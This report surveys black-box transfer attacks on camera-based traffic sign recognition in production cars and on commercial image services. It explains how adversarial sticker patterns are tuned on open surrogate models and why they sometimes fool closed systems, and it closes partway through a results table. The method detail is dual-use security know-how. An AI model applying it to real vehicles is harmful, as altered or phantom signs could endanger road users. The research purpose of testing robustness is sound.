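# Black-box transfer attacks on commercial driving systems, and how far results carry from one car model to another

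## What is a transfer attack, and why is it used to test closed driving systems?

Many recent cars have a camera behind the windscreen that films the road. Neural networks, which are programs trained on large sets of labelled pictures, detect lanes, vehicles and signs in the images. The car uses their output to warn the driver or, in some cases, to brake and steer. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a person can deliberately alter an input so that such a network gets it wrong while a human still reads it correctly. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and on the road it is usually a printed sticker or poster.

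The driving system in a production car is a closed product whose maker does not publish the network, so an outsider cannot compute which sticker pattern would mislead it. The usual workaround is a transfer attack. The attacker tunes the pattern on an open model, the surrogate model, and then tries it on the closed product, the target system. Sometimes the target makes the same mistake as the surrogate, but success on one car does not show that the pattern would work on another.

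NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as samples whose classification an attacker can change to a class they choose, often with a very small alteration. In symbols, a classifier f gives an image x the label f(x), and the attacker looks for a change ε such that f(x + ε) differs from f(x). *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) distinguishes targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, from untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label. On a road, ε often has to be larger because the pattern must survive printing, distance and changing light. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) found in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* that this required fairly strong alterations.

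### From the camera frame to the dashboard

Much of the testing on production cars concerns traffic sign recognition (TSR), the camera function that detects road signs and shows them to the driver or passes them to the car's controls. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 and found direct evidence of camera-based TSR for at least 13.

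A detector receives a stream of frames, commonly about 20 a second. In each frame, it draws boxes around candidate signs and gives each box a label and a confidence score. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, do this in a single pass over the image, which makes them fast. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify each region, which is slower but tends to be more accurate. Both types discard boxes that score below a threshold.

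Further software then decides which of the remaining detections to display and when, and the timing depends on what the sign means. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the cars that could read speed limits displayed a new limit only once the car was halfway past the sign, which makes sense because the limit applies from that point on. A STOP sign is useful only before the car reaches it, and one of the cars kept the STOP icon lit from the first detection until it had passed the sign. Wang and colleagues call this kind of design spatial memorisation, in which the system keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's location.

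Because of this extra layer, "success" can be measured in two ways. Model-level success means fooling the detector on camera frames, while system-level success means changing what the whole product shows or does. A sticker can have considerable model-level success without any system-level success, for instance if the detector misses a STOP sign in most frames but catches it in a few.

Attackers also aim for different errors. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign, an appearing attack makes it report a sign that is not there, and a misclassification attack makes it report one sign as another, such as a 50 km/h limit as 100. Wang and colleagues concentrated on hiding, on the grounds that it cancels the function altogether, but a phantom sign can also do harm. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in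 Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway, which could make a car slow sharply in front of following traffic. They also require that human observers do not take the pattern for a sign. Without this condition, a well-made counterfeit STOP sign would count as an attack, even though it would deceive people too and so reveal nothing in particular about the network.

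### A transfer attack, step by step

The attacker first chooses a surrogate. Any open model that does roughly the same job will work, though a closer match to the target presumably helps. Wang and colleagues used two detectors of different designs, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, to raise the chance that at least one would produce a pattern that carried over to the target. For STOP signs they used versions already trained on a large public set of everyday photographs, and for speed limits they trained their own versions on American road signs. Morgulis and colleagues trained their own classifiers on pictures of German speed-limit signs.

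The attacker then tunes the pattern entirely on a computer. Full access to the surrogate lets the attacker calculate its gradient, which measures how much each pixel of the pattern pushes the output towards or away from the desired error. Software adjusts the pattern to bring the output closer to that error, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. A pattern that works from only one viewpoint would be useless on a road, so attackers usually tune it over many simulated views at once, a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the altered sign x̃ that minimises the average of L(t(x̃)), where t is a random change of angle, distance or brightness, and L is a number that shrinks as the surrogate comes closer to the desired error.

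The third step is to print the result at full size. It can lose some of its effect here, because printers reproduce only part of a screen's colour range and the camera adds noise.

Finally, the attacker sets up the printed sign, drives the target car past it and records what the car does. In the plain form of the attack, the attacker doesn't use this result to tune the attack further. All the attacker's knowledge of networks comes from the surrogate, and the trial on the car only tests whether that knowledge carried over. Ma and colleagues followed the same order in 2025 when they designed their attack assuming full access, measured it across open models, and then tested it on two commercial TSR systems.

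### Three levels of access

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. For adversarial examples, threat models differ mainly in how much access the attacker has to the target.

| Access to the target | What the attacker sees | What an attempt costs |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture, parameters and every output | A computation |
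| Repeated queries | The target's answer to each input the attacker submits, either with scores or as a bare label | Very little for an online service; a printed sign and a drive for a car |
| Transfer only | Nothing during tuning, and only the final reaction in the trial | A computation on the surrogate, then one physical trial per finished pattern |

An attacker with white-box access needs no surrogate, because they can use the gradient of the target itself. An attacker who relies on repeated queries has to use trial and error instead. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can see whether each small change made the pattern better or worse, and can estimate the gradient from the differences. If it returns only a label, most small changes have no visible effect, and the attacker has to search for the boundary where the label changes. NIST reports that recent methods of this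 kind still typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. NIST counts both query attacks and transfer attacks as black-box, meaning that the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, and reserves grey-box for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of sticker attacks on traffic signs, notes that attacks transferred from a white-box model to other models are commonly called grey-box. Wang and colleagues use the clumsy but unambiguous term "transferability-based black-box". Anyone comparing success rates across papers should check what "black-box" means in each, because an attacker with a thousand queries has a large advantage over one with none.

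### Why a car pushes testers towards transfer

Most outsiders cannot do white-box testing. Commercial traffic sign recognition (TSR) systems are closed-source by default, and Wang and colleagues know of no effective way to reverse-engineer them in general. Morgulis and colleagues had no access to the weights or architecture of the system in their test car, or to the scores behind its decisions. They could read only its final output, from the CAN bus, the car's internal data network. An ordinary driver sees that output as an icon on the dashboard or as a manoeuvre.

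That leaves queries, and on paper a car does answer queries: put up a sign, drive past, look at the display. But the answer is a bare yes or no, and it arrives slowly. The car that Morgulis and colleagues tested recognised signs only while in motion, so they could not park it in front of a screen and flip through thousands of candidates. (Not every car has this restriction. At least three of the four that Wang and colleagues tested later could register a sign that the researchers held up in front of the stationary car, although for speed limits the result still appeared only after the car had driven on.)

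Wang and colleagues drove each car past the test signs on the roof of a parking structure at 5 miles per hour, starting about 50 metres away. After each pass, the driver had to circle back to the start, and someone had to swap the pattern by hand. Testing 14 signs with three runs each, 42 passes in all, took more than two hours per car, or about three minutes a pass. At that pace, a query attack that needed 1,000 queries would take roughly 50 hours of driving, with a new print for nearly every query. The lighting, one of the factors that physical attacks depend on most, would also change many times during those hours.

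Transfer moves nearly all of this effort onto a computer, but some physical testing remains because many patterns fail to carry over. Morgulis and colleagues expected fewer than 5% of their signs to work on the car. At that rate, a tester has to print at least 20 signs on average for each success, and they foresaw having to handle hundreds of full-size printouts. To avoid this, they used a television and a second classifier as a stand-in for the car. They displayed about 1,500 candidate signs on the television, filmed them with a camera, and ran the pictures through the second classifier, which had played no part in the tuning. Around 100 candidates passed, and the researchers chose the signs to print from those.

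Another reason Wang and colleagues chose transfer was that earlier papers had used the same set-up when they claimed effects on commercial cars, so it was the natural way to check those claims.

### A realistic attack can be a weak one

NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, and *The Outline of Deception* says they better represent real-world use. This seems right for road signs, since a transfer attack requires a computer, an open model and a printer, which many people have. But a realistic test can still use a weak attack.

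White-box tests assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the system. NIST acknowledges that few real attackers do, but the assumption lets testers find out how the system fares against the worst case. They have good reason to test this way, because researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood fairly weak attacks, and others have then broken them with better ones. A transfer attack is inherently fairly weak because its pattern is fitted to a different network from the one under test.

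A successful attack is therefore stronger evidence than an unsuccessful one. If a car reads the ordinary sign on every run and misses the altered one on every run, the product has failed on that pattern, however the attacker produced it. An unsuccessful attack is much harder to interpret. The product may be robust, but it's also possible that the surrogate was too unlike the target, that the pattern lost its effect in printing, or that the detector did make the error and the display software covered it up. There may even be a fault in the attack itself: Wang and colleagues had to rebuild three published attacks from the papers, with advice from the original authors, because none of the code was public. Someone in the driver's seat can't distinguish these cases, because the sign appears on the dashboard as it should in all of them.

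A transfer test leaves out some options open to a more determined attacker. Someone who owns the car can keep making passes for weeks. An attacker can also try model extraction, which means recovering a network's architecture or weights from the device that runs it. *BarraCUDA* (2023) describes recovering weights from small graphics processors by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. This takes five to six minutes per weight, which is slow for networks with millions of weights, although the work can run in parallel. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) bypassed the boot security of an Nvidia chip used in Tesla's Autopilot by disturbing its supply voltage, which requires physical access to the hardware. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of such side channels, notes that an attacker who has extracted a perception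 model can attack it white-box.

Even an attacker who has extracted a driving model may need a transfer attack. *Beyond Crash* (2026) considers an attacker who has obtained one version of a model while the victim's car runs another, for instance after a firmware update. The attacker then uses the extracted model as a surrogate, and it is presumably a much better one than any model available for download.

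Transfer tests are still worth running despite these limitations, because they are the only kind that most outside researchers can run on a production car. A negative result supports the conclusion that a particular low-effort attack failed with the surrogate model and printed sign used, but not that the car is safe from adversarial signs.

### Two meanings of "transfer across car models"

In this report, a car model is a commercial vehicle line and model year, such as a 2023 saloon from one maker, not a machine-learning model. The literature uses "transfer across car models" in two senses. This report uses the first, in which the attack fools the car's own system. For example, a sticker defeats one vehicle's sign recognition, and the tester wants to know whether it also defeats another's. In the second sense, the car is the object in the picture, and the attack makes someone else's detector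 miss it.

Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) studied the second kind in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*. They fixed flat screens to the back and side of a parked car, displayed adversarial patterns on them, and filmed the car with a phone from a range of angles. They had white-box access to the detector, YOLOv2, and measured the share of video frames in which it failed to detect a car. They tuned the patterns on images of a Hyundai Elantra and reached a failure rate of up to 80% with that car over a quarter circle of viewpoints. With the same patterns, the rate was 71% for a Fiat Tipo and 51% for a Toyota Corolla. They attributed the gap to appearance, because the Fiat resembled the Hyundai in shape and colour and the Toyota was a different colour.

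Hoory and colleagues' attack transferred among car models from three makers at rates of up to 71%. They used the same network, YOLOv2, throughout and changed only the car in front of the camera, so the figure doesn't measure transfer between the makers' driving systems, none of which were tested. When they changed the network, the transfer rate fell to between 10.5% and 13.8% on YOLOv3, a close relative of YOLOv2, and to zero on Fast R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which have a different architecture. The second experiment is closer to trying one sticker on several makers' cars, because the software the sticker has to fool may differ from one car to the next.

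## Why does a pattern tuned on one model sometimes fool another?

The patterns that Hoory and colleagues tuned on YOLOv2 kept a little of their effect on YOLOv3 and lost all of it on Fast R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. The partial success is more puzzling than the failures, because separately trained networks have different parameters, often many millions of them, and it isn't obvious why a pattern fitted to one set would affect another.

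### How far two gradients agree

A network's loss measures how far its answer is from the correct one, and an attacker who wants any wrong answer tries to increase the loss. The gradient of the loss is a vector, or arrow, in a space with one dimension per pixel value. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived what this implies for a transfer attack. Call the target's gradient g and the surrogate's gradient s, and let the attacker change the image by a total distance e. The attacker can't see g, so they move the image along s instead, which makes the change e × s/|s|. If the change is small, the target's loss rises by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of the change in each value times the target's gradient there. That sum comes to

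rise in the target's loss ≈ e × |g| × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with white-box access would move along g itself, so the angle would be zero, the cosine would be one, and the loss would rise by e × |g|. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

Suppose the target's gradient has length 3 and the attacker may change the image by 0.5. An attacker with white-box access can raise the target's loss by 1.5. An attacker using a surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the target's raises it by only 0.3. If the target gives a wrong answer only once its loss has risen by 1.5, the transfer attacker needs a change five times as large. At a cosine of zero the pattern doesn't change the target's loss, and at a negative cosine it lowers the loss, making a wrong answer less likely.

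A cosine of 0.2 is a lot of agreement. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, positive or negative, so two networks that reach 0.2 must have something in common.

(Many experiments limit the change to each pixel instead of the total distance. The attacker then moves every pixel by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of the surrogate's gradient. What matters in that case is how often the two gradients agree in sign, with more weight on the pixels to which the target is most sensitive.)

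The formula also contains the length of the target's gradient, which does not depend on the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, each in a simpler and a more complex version. Within each kind, the simpler version had shorter gradients and withstood white-box attacks better. A weak transfer result can therefore mean that the surrogate's gradient pointed in the wrong direction or that the target is not very sensitive in any direction. Testers can separate the two cases if they can compute both gradients, but testers of a production car have no access to the target's gradient.

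### Where the approximation breaks down

The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly with the input. Demontis and colleagues note that this is reasonable for small changes, but for larger ones only if the network's response is close to linear. A sticker on a road sign is a large change, since it can turn white pixels black. Both models' gradients shift direction over such a large change, so gradients that agree at the unaltered sign may not agree as the image moves away from it. The attacker recalculates the surrogate's gradient after every step, which keeps the pattern effective against the surrogate but may make it less effective against the target.

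The loss can also rise without causing an error. A detector that reports a STOP sign with 95% confidence can lose much of that confidence and still be above its detection threshold. At a cosine of 0.2, a pattern might therefore cause many errors on a target with narrow margins and none on a target with wide ones, so success rates don't rise in proportion to the cosine.

Attacks can also transfer better than the raw gradients suggest. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026; a different group from the Wang and colleagues of the traffic-sign tests) compared gradient maps of four ordinary image classifiers, simplified to mark each pixel value as positively sensitive, negatively sensitive or insensitive. The similarity between different classifiers' maps was close to zero. As the formula would predict, a plain gradient attack tuned on one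 classifier fooled the other three in only 2.8% of cases on average, when no pixel could change by more than 4/255 of the brightness range. But an attack designed for transfer reached 14.3% on the same networks under the same limit, so the networks evidently had more in common than their gradients at the unaltered image showed.

### Shared features

The formula measures the agreement between two networks but doesn't explain its cause. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced the agreement to the training data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They started from the premise that training rewards a network for using any signal that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it.

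"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. If the label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when y × f(x) is positive on average, so that it tends to point to the correct label. It is robustly useful if this average stays at or above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. The other useful features are non-robust. They predict the label well in ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse them with a small change. Two networks that learn from similar data are likely to pick up many of the same non-robust features, and a pattern that reverses those features in one network will also reverse them in the other.

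To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures that look mislabelled to a person, such as dogs labelled as cats. For each picture, they chose a wrong label, altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary network would assign that label, and stored it under that label. They then tested the new network on normal, correctly labelled pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, it got 63.3% right when the wrong labels had been chosen at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training.

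In a harder version, every picture of one class received the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible shapes from this set would get the test pictures wrong, because it would have learned, for example, to call dogs cats. The new network still got 43.7% right. It must have learned from the small alterations, so these carried information about the classes.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained five network architectures on the harder set, which they had made with a network called ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. We would expect this if transfer depends on shared features, but it is only a correlation, and five architectures is a small sample.

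Some patterns seem to exploit quirks of a single network. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples meant not to transfer and found that a network could not learn the classes from them. Ilyas and colleagues cite this result and do not claim that their explanation covers every adversarial example.

### Why a simpler surrogate can be better

Quirks also explain why less complex surrogates typically work better than more complex ones, as Demontis and colleagues found. The most capable open network is therefore not necessarily the best stand-in for a commercial product.

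The attacker's software changes the pattern in small steps, following the local slope of the surrogate's loss uphill. A complex network tends to have a rugged loss with many small peaks, and the software stops at one of them. The positions of these peaks depend on the particular pictures in the training set. If someone trained the same network again on a different sample of the same kind of pictures, many peaks would move, and the pattern might fail even on the retrained network. A simpler network has a smoother loss whose main slopes stay in place from one training set to the next, so the target is more likely to have them too.

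Demontis and colleagues measure this by the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given image across different training sets. They caution that the figure is comparable only between versions of the same kind of classifier. Their results do not show that a small detector always beats a large one as a surrogate for a car. They tested on digits, Android malware and faces, and a surrogate too simple to read road signs properly would presumably have little in common with one that can.

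### Several surrogates and random views

Attackers often tune one pattern on several surrogates at once, and the geometry above suggests why this should help. Suppose each network's gradient combines a part shared by all networks with an individual part unrelated to those of the others, and any two networks' gradients have a cosine of 0.2. Averaging the gradients of several surrogates keeps the shared part, while the individual parts partly cancel. The cosine between the average and the target's gradient is 0.2 with one surrogate, about 0.26 with two, and about 0.32 with four. It can't exceed 0.45 in this example, because the target's gradient also has an individual part, which no surrogate contains.

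Real surrogates are less independent than this. Two detectors from the same family, trained on the same public images, may share quirks that the target lacks, and averaging doesn't remove those quirks. A second surrogate therefore adds more if it is unlike the first.

An attacker can tune one pattern on several surrogates, or make a separate pattern for each surrogate and try them all, as Wang, Xie and colleagues did with their two detectors. Separate patterns need more trials on the target, but only one surrogate has to match the target well.

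Attackers randomly vary the image while tuning a pattern so that it will still work on a real road, and this probably helps the pattern transfer to other models for a similar reason. A pattern tuned on one fixed view can rely on the exact position of each pixel, and that effect is unlikely to carry over to another network. Averaging over many views makes the pattern rely less on exact positions and more on effects that are less specific to one network. The following study provides some evidence for this, though it is not a clean test.

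### Sixty deepfake detectors

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) set out to measure which similarities between surrogate and target matter for transfer. They studied deepfake detectors, which judge whether a picture of a face is genuine or manipulated. These detectors have no connection with driving, but the researchers could build as many as they liked and vary one property at a time, which nobody can do with production cars.

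They built 60 detectors by combining six backbones (the main body of a network), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. Three backbones were convolutional networks and three were transformers, the two main families of image architectures. Pretraining, the general training that a network receives before it learns its final task, used either everyday photographs or face recognition. The final training covered one of four kinds of manipulation, or all four together. Each detector served as surrogate for the other 59, which gives 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs for each attack.

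The researchers altered 2,000 manipulated pictures with two attacks, changing no pixel by more than 8/255. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and CW-EOT, which tunes the change over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. They counted an attack as successful if the detector classified the picture as fake before the attack and as genuine afterwards. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detectors they were tuned on, so low transfer did not mean that the attack itself had failed.

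To isolate each property, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that shared it with pairs that did not, while matching their other properties. The table gives the difference in transfer success, in percentage points.

| Surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| The same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| The same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| The same training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Only the architecture family | 3.7 | 7.1 |

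Every kind of similarity helped, but which one helped most depended on the attack. The best surrogate for AutoAttack shared the target's backbone, while pretraining and training data mattered more for CW-EOT. Ranking surrogates for a target therefore requires knowing which attack will be used. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone makes two detectors respond similarly to small changes, that shared data leads them to rely on similar cues, and that the two attacks exploit these different kinds of agreement. They did not measure gradients, so this is a conjecture.

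CW-EOT also transferred better overall, by 12.3 points. That fits the argument for random image changes, but the two attacks differ in other ways. CW-EOT aims to push each picture past the decision threshold by a margin. This may account for some of the gain, since Demontis and colleagues say it is widely accepted that high-confidence errors transfer better.

Average success rates understate the risk from an attacker who can use whichever surrogate and attack happen to work on each picture. Averaged over all surrogates, transfer success was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues found that if the attacker could choose for each picture, 64.5% of the fakes would get through, even after excluding surrogates that had the target's backbone or had been trained on all of its manipulated pictures. With every other detector allowed as a surrogate, the figure was 96.4%.

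The averages apply to an attacker who picks a surrogate without knowing how well it matches the target and makes a single attempt. The 64.5% applies to an attacker who can try every candidate (60 or 80 per picture under the study's rules, depending on the target) and see which one succeeds. An attacker without feedback from the target could not select candidates this way, so 64.5% should not be quoted as the expected success rate of a transfer attack. Nor does the 7.2% prove robustness, since most of the failures came from poorly matched surrogates.

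At the pace of the traffic-sign tests, a car owner could try 60 printed candidates once each in about three hours. The worst-case figure may be more relevant to that owner, although percentages measured on digital pictures of faces may not carry over to printed road signs.

The detectors also varied in quality. On a test set with all kinds of manipulation, they ranked a fake above a genuine picture 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some differences between detectors may be luck.

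### Do robust surrogates transfer better?

Some developers use adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. Networks trained this way are usually called robust. Studies disagree on whether they also make better surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) found no correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its transfer success. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reported a consistent advantage for robust surrogates.

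The groups disagree partly because they compared different things. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by how well they withstood a white-box attack. They picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, used these ten as surrogates against the other defended networks, and obtained correlation coefficients between −0.5 and 0.5 for their nine attacks. All ten surrogates were defended, so the experiment compares more robust surrogates with less robust ones but includes no ordinary surrogate. Ten surrogates are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

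Elsewhere in the paper, Fenaux and colleagues compared defended surrogates with ordinary ones, and those are the results to compare with Awad and colleagues' findings.

| | Fenaux and colleagues | Awad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 181 public networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large set of photographs | 36 architectures for ImageNet, each in an ordinary and a robust version; 8 surrogates and 16 targets in the transfer test |
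| Attacks | Nine | One, designed to transfer between architectures |
| Largest change per pixel | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet | 16/255 |
| Measure | Error rate, shown with the rate before the attack | Accuracy that remains after the attack |
| Robust targets, ImageNet | Error up 1.7 points with ordinary surrogates, 3.4 to 4.4 with robust ones | 48.1% accuracy left with ordinary surrogates, 13.2% with robust ones |
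| Ordinary targets, ImageNet | Error up 33.2 points with ordinary surrogates, 5.4 to 8.2 with robust ones | 32.9% accuracy left with ordinary surrogates, 26.6% with robust ones |

Both groups found that robust surrogates work better than ordinary ones against robust targets. Against ordinary targets, Awad and colleagues found a small advantage for robust surrogates, while Fenaux and colleagues found that ordinary surrogates did far more damage on ImageNet, with an even larger gap on CIFAR-10.

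Several differences in method could explain this. Fenaux and colleagues often used the ordinary surrogates recommended by each attack's inventors, which may have made ordinary surrogates look better than they are. Awad and colleagues trained their robust networks against changes of only 2/255, so these were probably closer to ordinary networks than many of the defended networks in Fenaux and colleagues' study. Awad and colleagues also measured accuracy after an attack, which makes some comparisons unreliable. Robust networks tend to be less accurate even without an attack, and this may account for part of the gap between 13.2% for robust targets and 26.6% for ordinary ones. Comparisons on the same targets, such as 13.2% against 48.1%, don't have this problem.

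The most likely cause, though, is the size of the change, which was four times as large in the ImageNet tests by Awad and colleagues. Their explanation of the advantage also supports this. Maps of the image regions that influenced a few of their networks showed that robust networks relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while ordinary ones relied on feather texture and background. They argue that a pattern that disrupts whole body parts will harm many networks, because many networks use them. Ilyas and colleagues attributed transfer to brittle features that people can't see, but the two explanations may be compatible, because a feature is robust only against changes up to a given size. A feature that survives a change of 2/255 may well be breakable at 16/255, and a surrogate that relies on such features will direct the attack at them.

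An outsider usually doesn't know whether a carmaker has used adversarial training. Fenaux and colleagues modeled the choice as a game between attacker and defender, and found that a defender loses about one percentage point at most by announcing it. The choice of surrogate matters much more. A tester who uses only ordinary surrogates could badly underestimate the risk to a defended target. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on defended networks added 17.2 points of error with a defended surrogate and 4.6 with an ordinary one.

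### When a generous limit inflates transfer

In July 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues showed how much transfer results depend on the test protocol. A common protocol lets every pixel change by up to 16/255 and counts any wrong answer as a success. They argue that changes this large can degrade the picture enough that many networks make mistakes even if they share no weakness.

With ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the best of seven attacks fooled three other ordinary networks in 71.9% of cases on average under this protocol. When the researchers cut the limit from 16/255 to 4/255, the best result fell to 14.3%. The same attack still succeeded 96.4% of the time on the surrogate itself, so the lower limit mainly reduced transfer. When they kept the limit at 16/255 but required one particular wrong answer, the best average was 11.7%. They used only pictures that every network had classified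 correctly before the attack, so existing mistakes couldn't count as successes.

The choice of surrogate mattered just as much. At 16/255, a plain gradient attack fooled ordinary targets 6.2% of the time when tuned on the ordinary ResNet-50 and 78.5% when tuned on a robust network called Swin-B. Awad and colleagues also found that robust surrogates had an advantage at this limit. At 4/255, the attack that had transferred best from the ordinary ResNet-50 was tuned instead on a robust version of the same architecture. It then fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 only 2.2% of the time, compared with an average of 14.3% from an ordinary surrogate, which agrees with Fenaux and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the networks differ between the two tests, but it supports the view that the two groups disagree about ordinary targets largely because they allowed changes of different sizes.

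Limiting each pixel's change to a few 255ths has no direct equivalent on a road, where a sticker may completely change the pixels it covers. The underlying problem still arises, because a large sticker can hide a sign just by covering it, whatever is printed on the sticker. If a detector misses the sign for that reason, the miss doesn't come from a weakness it shares with the surrogate.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues claim in their paper's title that "One Breach Exposes the Family", but the evidence for this is uneven. Among four robust classifiers at 4/255, the plain gradient attack transferred in 5.8% of cases on average. That rate is low, but these networks are hard to fool even with white-box access, where the attack succeeded in only 14% to 42% of cases. Their gradient maps also resembled one another, unlike those of the ordinary networks, so robust networks seem to share some weaknesses.

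The figures are far higher for purifiers, programs that clean an image before a classifier sees it. An attack tuned through one purifier fooled systems with eight other purifiers in 58% to 96% of cases, though transfer was much weaker when the attack was tuned through a poorly chosen one. To isolate the effect of the purifier, the researchers used the same classifier in every system and gave the attacker full access to it. Someone attacking a closed product would have to guess the classifier as well, so these rates can't serve as an estimate for a commercial system.

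## How well do transfer attacks work on closed products other than cars?

Researchers have tried far more adversarial examples on online services than on cars. A service takes a picture or recording over the internet and returns an answer, but its neural network stays secret, as it does in a car. Success rates range from a few per cent to more than 95%. Much of this variation comes from differences in the attacker's access, the target product, and what the researchers counted as a success.

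### A surrogate built from the target's own answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) described an early attack on a commercial service in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained networks on customers' labelled pictures, and got back a classifier that read 94.97% of test digits correctly. They could see only the label it gave each picture, not its architecture or parameters.

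They then built a surrogate by having the service label 150 digits and training a small network on the answers. They generated new pictures by changing the old ones in the directions in which their network's output changed fastest, had the service label these, and trained again. After six rounds the surrogate read only 81.20% of digits correctly, but adversarial examples tuned on it fooled the service 84.24% of the time. When the researchers started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the rate was 78.72%.

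The same method worked even better on classifiers trained through Amazon and Google. After 800 queries, Amazon's classifier mislabeled 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's mislabeled 88.94%. Amazon's classifier was a logistic regression, a much simpler technique than a deep network, as *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) also notes. The best surrogate after 800 queries was a logistic regression too.

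These rates are weak evidence of what transfer alone can do, because the attacker queried the target hundreds or thousands of times to build the surrogate. That makes this a query attack with a transfer step at the end. The targets were also not finished products. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service in these tests is trained on the customer's own data, whereas Google's Cloud Vision service comes already trained on large amounts of Google's data. Each pixel could change by up to 30% of the brightness range, which leaves a black-and-white digit readable but would be conspicuous in a photograph.

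Papernot and colleagues also ran the attack on a road-sign classifier that they had built themselves, trained on German signs, and then treated as closed. It misclassified 64% to 69% of the altered pictures. The least accurate of their three surrogates classified 60% of signs correctly, compared with 71% for the other two, but its altered pictures fooled the classifier at least as often as theirs did.

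### Transfer without queries

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) attacked Clarifai.com, a commercial service that labels photographs, without querying it to build a surrogate. The researchers judged that the service had labelled all 100 of their original photographs correctly. They tuned altered versions on public networks, using either one network (VGG-16) or four at once, and submitted 400 of them.

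Half of the altered pictures sent to Clarifai were untargeted, and the researchers report only that most of them worked. The other half each aimed at a particular wrong label. Of those tuned on VGG-16, 57% drew labels unrelated to the picture, but only 2% drew a label close to the target. With four surrogate models, the figures were 76% and 18%. Clarifai's labels differed from the surrogates' labels, so the researchers had to judge by eye what counted as close. In one success, they altered a picture of a viaduct so that the surrogates would label it a window screen, and Clarifai returned "window", "wall", "old", "decoration" and "design".

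The pictures tuned on four networks were also changed more than those tuned on one, by about 31 brightness levels out of 255 compared with about 24 (root-mean-square averages). This larger change, rather than the extra surrogates, may explain part of the rise from 57% to 76%. It probably doesn't explain the rise from 2% to 18%, because larger changes had not helped single-surrogate attacks reach the chosen label on open networks.

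Liu and colleagues also tuned their attack on four of their five open networks and tested it on the fifth. It produced the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases, depending on which network they left out. Clarifai's 18% falls inside that range, so Clarifai was not an unusually hard target.

### Four cloud services compared

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) compared how well transfer attacks work on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They combined different surrogates, training methods and nine attack algorithms into 180 settings and applied each to the same 200 photographs, producing 36,000 altered pictures. They repeated this with 200 portraits, which the services had to classify as male or female.

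Scoring the attacks was difficult because each service uses its own labels and returns several at once. For a picture of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "sports" with 91.7% confidence, "sphere" with 86.7% and "baseball" with 78.9%. For each service, Mao and colleagues listed the labels they would accept for each of ten kinds of object, and they ignored labels below a confidence threshold. They counted a picture as misclassified if no acceptable label for its true class remained, and as matched if the response included the label that the surrogate gave to the altered picture.

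| Service | Misclassified | Matched | Misclassified with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
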